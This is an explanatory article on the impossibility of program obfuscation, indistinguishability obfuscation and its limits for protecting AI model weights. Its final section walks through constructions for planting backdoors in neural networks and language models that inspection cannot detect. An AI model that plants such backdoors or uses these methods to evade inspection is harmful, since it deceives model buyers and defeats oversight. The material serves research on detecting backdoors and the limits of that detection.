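# The impossibility of program obfuscation and what it means for AI interpretability

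## What obfuscation is, and the 2001 proof that its strongest form is impossible

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it still computes the same function but its code becomes unintelligible. Software makers use rough versions of it to protect proprietary algorithms and keys, and malware authors use them to slow down analysts. These methods split up constants, scatter the pieces through the code and tangle the order of execution, but a skilled reverse engineer with enough time can generally defeat them. Cryptographers hoped for a much stronger general method, with a mathematical guarantee that anyone holding the rewritten code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it.

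In 2001 Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich, Russell Impagliazzo, Steven Rudich, Amit Sahai, Salil Vadhan and Ke Yang proved that no such general method exists. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012), the journal version of their paper, contains the full proof and its extensions.

A trained neural network is a program too, and its weights are its code. People therefore cite the theorem in arguments about whether researchers can understand AI models or find hidden malicious behaviour from their weights, and whether a company can protect weights it has handed over. How much the theorem supports these arguments depends on exactly what it rules out and how the proof works.

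### Circuits, access and secrets

The theorem is mainly about circuits, which are programs with a fixed input length, written as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. An algorithm, which may use randomness, is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power, as does the 2^-k chance of guessing a random k-bit secret.

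Someone with white-box access to a program has its full code, while someone with black-box access can only choose inputs and see the outputs. For some programs, having the code is no advantage. If a program adds 3 to its input, a few queries are enough to work that out, so an obfuscator has nothing to hide. Obfuscation is only interesting for functions that are hard to learn from queries.

The secrets come from two further objects, one-way functions and pseudorandom functions. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is quick, while nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A pseudorandom function has a secret key built into it, and no efficient observer without the key can tell its outputs from random strings. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions and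 secret-key encryption from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of cryptography depends on their existence.

### The definition

The notion that Barak and colleagues ruled out is virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. An obfuscator O achieves it if three conditions hold for every circuit C:

1. O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
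3. For every efficient attacker A that reads O(C) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient simulator S that can only query C and yet outputs 1 with almost the same probability:

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

The superscript C means black-box access to C, the simulator also receives the size of C, and ε is a negligible function. The size limit in the second condition rules out a trivial solution, a complete table of inputs and outputs. Such a table would reveal only the function itself, but it would need 2^128 rows for 128-bit inputs.

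The definition allows the attacker only one bit of output because it would be trivially impossible to meet if the attacker could output whole programs. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014), a blog post for non-specialists, explains this with a program that signs digital certificates using a key stored inside it. A person who holds an obfuscated copy can keep signing certificates forever, while a person who can only send requests to a sealed machine can't get new signatures once it is switched off. If the signature scheme is secure, no number of past signatures will let the second person sign new certificates. The holder of the code can therefore always output a working program, which someone with only query access can't produce.

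Asking for a single bit of output removes the objection. It also makes the definition about as weak as a black-box definition can be, so proving it impossible to satisfy rules out more. Any definition that also requires the obfuscator to hide longer outputs includes this one as a special case and is therefore impossible to satisfy too.

### The proof for two programs

Barak and colleagues began with an obfuscator that has to protect two programs at once. The programs are built from two random 128-bit strings, α and β. Program C outputs β on input α and 128 zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

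Suppose someone obfuscates both programs, C and D, and hands over the results. The recipient can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C once and get a 1, without needing to understand a line of either program. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the obfuscated C must still map α to β, and the obfuscated D must still test whatever code it receives.

A person with black-box access can send strings to C and programs to D, but cannot send C to D without having C's code. Each string sent to C equals α with probability 2^-128, and each program sent to D has the same probability of mapping α to β. After 2^40 queries, about a trillion, the chance of having seen anything except zeros is around 2^40 × 2^-128 = 2^-88, or one in 3 × 10^26. As long as the person has seen only zeros, C's outputs match those of Z, a program that outputs zeros on every input.

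The attacker runs the second program on the first and outputs the result. On the pair (C, D) it always outputs 1. On the pair (Z, D) it outputs 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^-128. If the obfuscator were secure, some simulator would match both probabilities using queries alone. But a simulator that makes 2^40 queries behaves identically on the two pairs except with probability about 2^-88, so it cannot match both, which contradicts the assumption that the obfuscator is secure.

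D runs code it receives as input, which might never halt, so D outputs 0 if the code hasn't finished after a fixed number of steps. The designer of D can set this limit in advance, high enough for the obfuscated C to finish, because an obfuscator may slow C down only by a polynomial factor.

Someone who holds the obfuscated program C has what Barak and colleagues call "a succinct description of the function", which someone who can only query the function lacks. The holder can compute on this description or feed it to another program. This advantage is more limited than the word "unintelligible" might suggest, since the attacker treats C as an opaque object throughout.

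### From two programs to one circuit

The definition applies to a single program, so the proof combines C and D into one program, F. F takes an extra bit b at the front of its input and behaves like C if b is 0 and like D if b is 1. Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately. Someone who holds an obfuscated F, however, can set b to 0 to get a working copy of C and to 1 to get a working copy of D, then run the copy of D on the copy of C. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

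For circuits it fails, and the reason is length. A circuit has a fixed number of input bits and is always larger than that number. The copies of C and D that the holder cuts out of the obfuscated F are each about as large as the whole of it, so the copy of C is too long to fit into the input of the copy of D. Giving D a longer input does not help, because that makes F larger and the copy of C grows with it. (With two separate circuits the trouble is mild. The size of C does not depend on D, so the designer of D can simply leave room for whatever the obfuscator makes of C.)

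Barak and colleagues solved this by redesigning D so that it never has to take in the whole of C. The new D contains a secret encryption key and offers three services:

- On request it gives out an encryption of any bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns a fresh encryption of the result.
- Given 128 encrypted bits, it decrypts them and, if they spell β, outputs α.

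The holder can now run C on α without knowing α. They request the encrypted bits of α and then work through the copy of C gate by gate. If an AND gate takes the third and seventh bits of α, for example, they submit those two ciphertexts with the instruction AND and get back an encryption of the result. After the last gate, they have an encryption of C(α), which is β. They submit this to the last service, which returns α. Every request is short, however large the circuit. An obfuscated copy of C with ten million gates takes 128 requests for the encrypted bits, ten million for the gates and one at the end. Once the holder has α, they run the copy of C on it and check whether the output is zero, which distinguishes C from Z.

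A querier can also use all three services, but has no gates to go through. They can evaluate their own circuits on the hidden α. But to get anything from the last service, they need ciphertexts that decrypt to β, and nothing they have seen so far depends on β.

The proof must also show that the gate service does not undermine the encryption. The paper's scheme encrypts a bit b as the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), where r is a random string, f_K is a pseudorandom function with key K, and ⊕ flips b if f_K(r) is 1. If the gate service's answers are replaced, one after another, with encryptions of 0, anyone who notices a replacement can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1, and so has broken the scheme. The querier therefore learns nothing from the service. By the same reasoning, the encrypted bits of α can be replaced with encryptions of 0, and then the querier has no information about α.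 A second pseudorandom function supplies the random strings, because a circuit must give the same output each time it receives the same input.

The circuit proof uses encryption and pseudorandom functions, which both exist if one-way functions do. The existence of one-way functions is its only unproved assumption, and the proof doesn't need it for obfuscators that themselves run efficiently. Suppose an efficient VBB obfuscator existed. Take a random α and a single random bit b, and obfuscate the circuit that outputs b on α and 0 elsewhere. The obfuscated code is easy to compute from α, b and the obfuscator's coin tosses. This computation must be hard to invert, because inverting it would reveal b, which someone who can only query the circuit can't guess much better than by tossing a coin. An efficient VBB obfuscator would therefore give us one-way functions, but VBB obfuscators can't exist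 if one-way functions do, so no efficient VBB obfuscator exists.

### How far the impossibility extends

Barak and colleagues strengthened the result by adding a third program to the construction. On input α, it outputs the full code of D and another random secret, γ. Anyone with any working implementation can recover α as before, then use it to obtain the rest and write out the original source code exactly, in time roughly quadratic in the implementation's running time. Someone who can only query the programs cannot distinguish γ from random noise. Barak and colleagues called such a set of programs an unobfuscatable ensemble, though "unobfuscatable family" is the more common term.

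No obfuscator can work for such a family, even with unlimited running time, because the attack works on every circuit that computes the function, however that circuit was produced. The result for unlimited running time again assumes that one-way functions exist. The impossibility also holds if the obfuscator is allowed to fail on most of the family and has to hide only one fixed bit from one fixed attacker.

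The family can also be built into useful cryptography. Any secure signature scheme with signing key SK can be changed so that each signature on a message m also includes the output on m of a circuit C from the family, and SK masked with C's hidden secret. People who see only signatures cannot remove the mask, so the scheme is as secure as before. But anyone who gets a signing program, however obfuscated, can reconstruct C, compute the mask and recover SK. Barak and colleagues built secret-key encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions with the same defect. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had suggested creating public-key encryption by scrambling the code of a secret-key encryption program and publishing it. The defective encryption schemes show that no obfuscator can make this work for every secret-key scheme, though it may work for particular ones, and public-key encryption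 can be built in other ways.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" also shows that the family can be built from simpler programs if factoring a certain type of product of two primes is hard. Under that assumption, the family fits inside TC0, the class of circuits made of threshold gates (gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1) with a number of layers that stays constant as the input grows. The construction uses pseudorandom functions that Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had built in TC0 under the same assumption. In general, the family is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class of circuits too weak to contain it will also be too weak for much of cryptography.

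Another way to weaken the definition is to let the obfuscated program make mistakes. Barak and colleagues ruled this out for obfuscators that get each input right with high probability over their own coin tosses. They had to repair one step of the proof, because the attacker's requests to the gate service depend on the structure of the copy of C, and a malicious obfuscator could arrange for errors at precisely those requests. In the repaired proof, the attacker randomises the ciphertexts at every step. Each request then depends on the circuit only through two hidden bits and the choice of one of 16 gates, which makes 64 cases, so an error rate of ε per input becomes at most 64ε per request.

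They left open a weaker approximation, in which the obfuscated program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. The original counterexample does not rule this out, because C outputs zeros on all but one of its 2^128 inputs. An obfuscator could replace C with Z, which would be right on almost every input and leave the attacker with nothing to find.

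*On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* (Bitansky and Paneth, 2012) has since answered the question in the negative for the uniform distribution. It constructs families of programs that cannot be obfuscated even if the result has to agree with the original on only slightly more than half of uniformly random inputs. Below one half, the function that the program approximates is no longer unique. The proof assumes trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange a set and become easy to invert with a secret key. This is a stronger assumption than one-way functions alone, which suffice to prove impossibility for a variant in which the obfuscated program may refuse to answer on most inputs but may never answer wrongly. The journal version, *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (Bitansky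 and Paneth, 2015), describes the question of Barak and colleagues as settled.

### Contrived programs and natural ones

The proof relies on programs that nobody would write for any other purpose. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and some ordinary programs can be VBB-obfuscated, the best-known being the password check. As *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* explains, a program that stores a salted hash of the password and compares it with the hash of the user's input is a secure obfuscation of a program that stores the password itself. This holds if the hash function behaves ideally and the password is random and long, which the passwords people choose are not. The password check is nearly the same as program C, but returns "true" instead of β. The difficulty therefore comes from combining C with D, which accepts code as input and has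 the right test built in, rather than from C alone.

Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to the counterexample. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argued that most programs of interest probably can't be obfuscated if the attacker also has some auxiliary information, as is normal when the program is part of a larger system. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, extended the result to every family of pseudorandom functions, assuming that a weaker kind of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible.

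One of their arguments uses a long list of inputs to the function and a bit encrypted so that only someone with a small circuit that gives the right outputs on the whole list can decrypt it. The attacker gets this ciphertext as the auxiliary information. The obfuscated program is such a circuit, so anyone who holds it can decrypt the bit. Someone who can only query the function can collect all the outputs on the list, but they look random, so that person can't compress them into a small circuit and decrypt the bit. The function in this argument is natural, but the auxiliary information is contrived.

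These results use a more demanding definition than the original one, so they do not prove that the pseudorandom functions in everyday use cannot be obfuscated under the original VBB definition. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the line between programs that can and cannot be VBB-obfuscated was still poorly understood. Positive results exist only for restricted and mostly simple classes of programs.

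Barak and colleagues found an artificial setting in which efficient circuit obfuscators exist. There, circuits may call on an external device that stores programs and runs them on request, and nobody can open the device to examine its gates. An ordinary random oracle, a public function with random outputs that everyone may consult, is not enough. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth proved in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (2015) that some families remain unobfuscatable even if both the obfuscator and the obfuscated program can use such an oracle, again assuming trapdoor permutations.

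### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on all circuits, but it does not show that every obfuscated program's secrets can be recovered. The attack in the proof works on programs designed to be vulnerable to it, so knowing the proof is little help in analyzing commercial obfuscated software.

Makers of such software lose the chance to claim the kind of guarantee that digital signatures offer. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme requires that an attacker who has obtained signatures on messages of their own choosing still cannot forge one on any new message, even a meaningless one. Few applications need that much protection, but because the definition is precise and broad, an engineer can put a signature scheme into a new system without asking which messages will pass through it. Obfuscation in practice has worked in the older way,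 where an inventor makes loose claims, customers rely on them, somebody breaks the product, and the inventor patches it. Testing is a poor substitute for a definition because it can show that software behaves well on the inputs ordinary users supply, but an attacker looks for inputs that no tester tried.

Any achievable guarantee therefore has to be weaker. A weaker guarantee might promise only that nobody can reconstruct a program's original source code from its obfuscated version when its function is hard to learn from queries. The unobfuscatable family rules out even this, because the source code of its programs can be recovered from any obfuscated version. One option is to restrict the guarantee to a useful class of programs that excludes the family. Another is to drop the comparison with a black box. Barak and colleagues proposed two definitions of this second kind in the same paper,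 and indistinguishability obfuscation is the weaker of them.

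## Indistinguishability obfuscation and the protection of model weights

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) keeps the first two conditions of the VBB definition, so the obfuscated circuit must compute the same function and be at most polynomially larger. The third condition no longer mentions a black box. It compares two programs instead. For every efficient attacker A there must be a negligible function ε such that, for any two circuits C1 and C2 that have the same size k and compute the same function,

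|Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C2)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

In other words, an attacker may write two such circuits and give them to someone who obfuscates one at random. The attacker can't do much better than a coin toss at guessing from the result which circuit was obfuscated.

The circuit "x AND NOT x", where x is a single bit, has two gates and always outputs 0. A second circuit outputs the constant 0 and has idle gates that make it the same size. If one of the two is obfuscated with iO, nobody can efficiently tell which one the programmer wrote. iO also hides a password left in a part of a program that never affects the output, because a program with a different password there computes the same function.

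iO guarantees nothing about a secret that every equivalent program reveals. This is how it escapes the 2001 theorem. Queries to the combined program F do not reveal α, so a VBB obfuscator would have to hide it, but anyone with a working implementation of F can recover it. Two equivalent implementations both give away the same α, which is no help in telling them apart, so F is not a counterexample to iO.

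The definition also does not cover programs that compute different functions, even if they differ on only one input, as C and Z do. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they differ, given code for both.

### As good as any other obfuscator

With unlimited time, iO is easy. Given a circuit, the obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore have identical obfuscations. The search is hopeless in practice, since comparing two circuits on every 128-bit input takes 2^128 runs of each, and Barak and colleagues drew only "very slight" hope from it. But because the search works in principle, nobody can rule out iO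 as thoroughly as VBB obfuscation, which is impossible even with unlimited running time.

An efficient iO obfuscator would be at least as good as any other obfuscator. Let O be the iO obfuscator and O′ another obfuscator whose output size depends only on the size of the input circuit. Let P be a circuit C padded with idle gates to the size of O′(C). P and O′(C) have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently tell O(P) from O(O′(C)). If an attacker can extract a fact from O(P), they can therefore extract it from O(O′(C)) too. Anyone who holds O′(C) can run O on it to produce O(O′(C)), so they can extract the same fact from O′(C).

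Password checks illustrate what this is worth. A check that stores a salted hash hides a long random password. A programmer who had never heard of hashing could store the password in plain text, pad the program and apply iO, and the result would hide the password just as well. (This assumes that no other input has the same hash. Otherwise the two checks compute slightly different functions.)

Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in 2007 that the converse holds for efficient obfuscators, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. The guarantee is only relative, so the owner of a particular program can't learn from it which secrets the best obfuscator would hide. For F, even the best obfuscator can't hide α.

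Cryptographers get firmer guarantees by designing programs with interchangeable secrets. Suppose a program gives the same outputs whichever of two independent keys it contains. The version containing only the second key cannot reveal the first. Since iO makes the two obfuscated versions indistinguishable, the obfuscated version containing the first key can't reveal it either.

### From the 2013 candidate to standard assumptions

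For more than a decade nobody had a plausible way to build efficient iO. Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters published the first candidate for all circuits in 2013. They hid the program with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user runs the encrypted program and gets an encrypted output. A small second program decrypts that output only if the user supplies a proof that they ran the computation correctly. Without this check, the user could use the second program to decrypt the hidden one. Only the second program needs iO, and it is a shallow circuit, so an obfuscator for shallow circuits is enough to obfuscate all circuits.

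Garg and colleagues used multilinear maps to obfuscate the shallow circuits. These maps allow anyone to add and multiply hidden numbers a limited number of times and then test whether the result is zero. Their security rested on a new assumption, which attackers broke by exploiting what successful zero tests leak about the hidden numbers. The early schemes also made programs much larger. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes a line of constructions in which a formula of size s grew to about s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. Even at s^5, ignoring constant factors, a formula of size 1,000 grows to 10^15.

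In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction without multilinear maps or other newly invented objects. It uses four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied:

- Learning with errors (LWE): it is hard to find a secret list of numbers from many linear equations in them if every equation contains a small random error.
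- Learning parity with noise (LPN): this is also hard if most of the equations are exact but a few, at unknown positions, are off by a random amount.
- A simple pseudorandom generator: some function stretches a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
- Decision Diffie–Hellman (DDH): in certain algebraic groups, someone who sees g^a and g^b can't tell g^(ab) from a random element.

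All four assumptions have to hold against subexponential attacks, which may take about 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c between 0 and 1. Two years later, Jain, Lin and Sahai found a construction that does not need LWE. A large quantum computer would break both constructions, because it could solve the algebraic group problems they rely on.

### The cost of running it

The theoretical overhead has since fallen sharply. If there is a short proof that two programs are equivalent, a 2025 scheme by Ma, Dai and Shi makes the size of the obfuscated program only slightly more than proportional to the size of the circuit and the proof. Such formulas leave out constant factors, which are large enough here to make obfuscation impractical. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), an explanatory blog post, running one of the mainstream protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

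Much of this running time comes from how the protocols handle inputs. They start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. To turn this into iO, the user has to run the encryption algorithm inside the scheme again for every input bit. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced this recursion with matrix multiplications, which they estimate to be at least 2^118 times faster. The step now takes up a tiny share of the running time, but decrypting the functional encryption takes as long as before, and they still describe iO as "far from practical".

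Suegami's team works within PSE, a research group of the Ethereum Foundation, and has implemented parts of the scheme. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A table listing the circuit's output for each of its 16 possible inputs would compute the same function and reveal no more, since anyone with the obfuscated circuit can try all 16.

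Even that code was incomplete. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami said that it encrypted a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, supported only linear operations on encrypted data, and lacked the hashing step that leads to full iO. The chosen parameters might also have been too small to be secure. In its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, PSE set a target of at least 64 input bits, or eight characters of text, by the third quarter, which would be the first result "beyond lookup-table scale". In July 2026, *Obfuscation (Part II)* still called Diamond iO infeasible, though perhaps only a few optimizations away from a first use.

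Another approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for different ones that compute the same thing, until the original structure is unrecognisable. Its security does not rest on a reduction to a hard mathematical problem. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) compares this approach with the design of hash functions, which came to be trusted through decades of attacks and repairs. The developers hope to use AI to compress that process into a few years, which the post describes as "a wild and risky bet".

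### Attacks on the assumptions

Diamond iO is faster partly because it relies on less tested assumptions. One of them, evasive LWE, states roughly that certain hints about an LWE problem are harmless unless they help an attacker in an obvious way. Two groups published attacks on versions of it in 2025. Suegami replied that a rounding step, or a fixed and honestly designed pseudorandom function, would block these attacks. Suegami's team introduced another of the assumptions, all-product LWE, and in 2025 had not managed to derive it from an older one.

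AI systems now take part in this kind of cryptanalysis. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that attacks certain problems on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and LWE is a lattice problem. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption faster. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. Anthropic reported no improved attack by ordinary computers, and no improved attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed the results the same day, though some of its members had seen them two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that against current encryption standards, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than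 the best earlier attacks. Ryan (2026) likewise writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

For iO, an attack can matter even if it is useless at practical sizes, because the security proofs assume that subexponential attacks fail. A quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for ordinary LWE would refute that assumption for any scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Jain, Lin and Sahai do not claim that their construction resists them. Diamond iO is more exposed, but Suegami stated its assumptions for unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's algorithm does not affect. An implementer who switched to structured lattices for speed would lose this protection.

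*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, had presented another attack nine days earlier. The attack runs on ordinary computers but depends on a theorem from separate preprints, and Smart does not present it as practical. Its running time is about 2^(n/√log n) in the most favourable cases, which is so close to exponential that the attack would not refute the subexponential assumptions even if every step were correct.

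Mistakes in the layers built on the assumptions may be a more immediate danger. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for errors in published cryptographic schemes. Eight schemes failed, including a commitment scheme (the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope) that could be opened to any message. Each failure was one layer above the underlying assumption. An iO scheme has many such layers, and Suegami's team had already found that they couldn't prove the security of the pseudorandom function they first chose for their code.

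Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) mentions separate AI discoveries about systems in current use, which the companies have disclosed only privately. Outsiders can't tell whether these discoveries affect any assumption behind iO.

### Handing over a model without its weights

Suppose a developer wants customers to run a model on their own computers without getting its weights. The developer might want to keep the parameters secret, to stop customers from copying what the model does, or to stop them from modifying it. Obfuscation helps much more with some of these aims than with others.

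The 2001 theorem rules out a guarantee of secrecy that covers every neural network. If factoring is hard, the unobfuscatable family can be computed by threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, and a threshold gate is a simple artificial neuron. But someone would have to build such a network on purpose. Neither the theorem nor the known positive results, which concern much simpler programs, show whether a network trained on text or images can be obfuscated.

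For the parameters, iO directly hides only which of several equivalent networks the developer started from. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged (in exact arithmetic), so iO hides their order. It also hides weights that never affect an output. Hiding these details is worth little to a developer. The best-possible property may offer much more, because it means iO will hide a network's valuable internals if any obfuscator can, but nobody knows whether one can. The trick with interchangeable keys is hard to apply to weights because it would need a second, independent set of weights for exactly the same function, and two training runs normally produce networks that disagree on some inputs.

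*Obfuscation* (2026) points out that an obfuscated program can't prevent people from copying it. This would be true even of a model obfuscated by a perfect black-box obfuscator. Customers could pass the model file on, and the recipients could run it for as long as they like. They could also train their own model on its answers, and the developer would have no way to count their questions or cut off their access.

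How well such imitation works depends on the function. If a program reports whether its input is smaller than a secret 128-bit number, a user can find the number with 128 queries by binary search. Anyone who can learn a function from queries in this way can write a new program for it, so obfuscation can't keep the function secret. With a pseudorandom function, by contrast, seeing earlier outputs doesn't help predict the next one. Large AI models presumably lie somewhere between. However, an inexact copy that gives similar answers to the questions customers usually ask may be enough to take customers from the developer. A definition of learning that requires the whole function doesn't cover this case.

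Obfuscation would probably help most against modification. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the weights directly, and anyone with readable code can delete a filter that blocks certain answers. If the obfuscator were strong enough, the developer could also build in a check that makes the model answer only requests the developer has signed. Recipients could still wrap the program in code that changes the questions or the answers. They could also fix part of the input permanently, as the attacker in the 2001 proof does to get a copy of C from F.

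### Interfaces, encryption and trusted hardware

The simplest way for a developer to keep weights secret is to run the model on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which gives them literal black-box access. The developer can limit the number of requests, look for signs that someone is imitating the model, and switch the service off. But customers have to send the developer their data, and an intruder who breaks into the servers may still get the weights.

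Encryption at rest keeps the weights encrypted in storage, which protects them if a disk is stolen. It does not protect them from a customer who runs the model on their own computer, because that computer has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Trusted hardware addresses that problem by decrypting the program only inside a chip designed so that even its owner can't see inside. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) used secure hardware to obfuscate general programs with a black-box guarantee that software alone can't provide. Such a system is secure only if the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody manages to open the chip. PSE's iO project aims to make that trust unnecessary. But a chip can stop answering after a fixed number of requests, a limit that no obfuscated program can enforce because its user can always go back to a fresh copy.

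### Watermarks

A developer who can't prevent copying might settle for proving where a copy came from. A watermarking scheme has one procedure that embeds a message in a program and another that extracts it with a secret key. The extractor should almost never find a message in an unmarked program. Barak and colleagues studied watermarking schemes that leave the program's function exactly unchanged. They showed that if efficient iO exists, no such scheme can meet even the very weak requirement that every efficient attempt to remove the mark must sometimes fail.

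To remove the mark, the pirate only has to obfuscate the marked program with iO. If the original, unmarked program is padded to the same size, the two programs compute the same function, so nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The extractor almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated padded program, so it can't often find one in the obfuscated marked program either, or it would distinguish the two. A pirate can remove some marks without iO. For example, if a developer encodes a message in the order of a network's neurons, shuffling the neurons erases it.

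The argument does not apply to watermarks that change a few outputs. A developer could train a model to give an odd answer to one secret, randomly chosen question. The marked and unmarked models then compute different functions, so iO does not guarantee that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Barak and colleagues suggested that obfuscation could strengthen such a watermark by hiding the change. The mark would survive in every exact copy of the model, but probably not in an imitation trained on its answers, because the imitator is unlikely to ask the secret question. If the planted answer is harmful, the same technique produces a backdoor.

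## Backdoors that inspection of a model cannot find

Suppose a bank buys a loan-approval model from an outside company and tests it on past applications. The test will show how accurate the model is in typical cases, but probably not whether the company planted a backdoor. For example, changing the last digits of the requested amount in a certain way might make the model approve any application, and the company could sell this trick to applicants. The bank's test data would almost certainly contain no example of it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this scenario to ask whether closer inspection would help the bank.

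The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest one takes data and returns a model. The malicious one also returns a secret key, which lets anyone who has it change an input slightly so that it triggers the backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector who can only query the model can tell which procedure produced it. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the inspector has all the weights. Both properties are relative to a particular honest procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable relative to one training method might be detectable relative to another.

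### Hiding from queries and hiding from readers

It is easy to hide a backdoor from an inspector who can only query the model. Program C from the 2001 proof differs from the all-zeros program on one input in 2^128, and nobody will find that input by trial. Goldwasser and colleagues build a more useful backdoor from digital signatures. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. A valid signature overrides the model's normal answer, and otherwise the model behaves as before. To find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, an inspector would have to forge a signature. The construction works for every model if one-way functions exist, since they are enough to build signature schemes. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that people who have seen many triggers still can't make new ones.

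Someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But they can't produce a trigger, because the model contains only the public key for checking signatures, not the secret key for making them. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because any network can be converted into an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights) leaves unchanged.

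Their white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts, so training changes only the output layer. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and cheats only in the random draw. The hidden weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise but follow a periodic pattern along a secret direction, which serves as the key. Finding the pattern requires solving a continuous version of the LWE problem, which is as hard as certain problems on arbitrary lattices. An inspector fails even if the trainer also hands over the training data and the random numbers. A second version, for one-hidden-layer networks with the more common ReLU units, assumes that it is hard to find a faint signal confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

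Neither version uses iO. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the signature check to hide it from anyone inspecting the model, but concluded that the guarantees of iO "are not strong enough". Those guarantees cover only programs that compute the same function, and a model with a backdoor computes a different function from one without.

The white-box backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to get the key. A client can also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers for training and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them, although producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

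*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) proves a far more general result by assuming that honest developers apply iO to every network before release, to protect their intellectual property and training data. If iO and one-way functions exist, a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable can be added to any training method followed by this step. The proof needs one-way functions because iO only guarantees that programs computing the same function are indistinguishable once obfuscated, and a model with a backdoor computes a different function from one without. A similar result holds for language models, given a method for concealing messages in ordinary text.

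The threat depends heavily on the assumption that honest developers also obfuscate their networks. If most developers release plain weights, an obfuscated network stands out, and a cautious buyer can refuse it. The theorem shows only that the buyer can't tell which of two obfuscated networks has the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and iO currently requires too much computation for anyone to run them.

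Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise both earlier results. They consider honest models contrived if they must already contain obfuscated circuits. They also note that in the lattice version of the 2022 backdoor, an outsider without the key can efficiently find better ways to fool the model than the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage.

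Their own backdoor works in deep networks that satisfy three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers can stretch or shrink distances only by a bounded factor, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The key is a vector z such that, for every input x, the network gives nearly the same output on x and x + z. An attacker could use this to cause false matches between different inputs. Even with unlimited computing time, no test can tell a backdoored network from an honestly built one with an advantage much above √(m/n). If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, this bound is about 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

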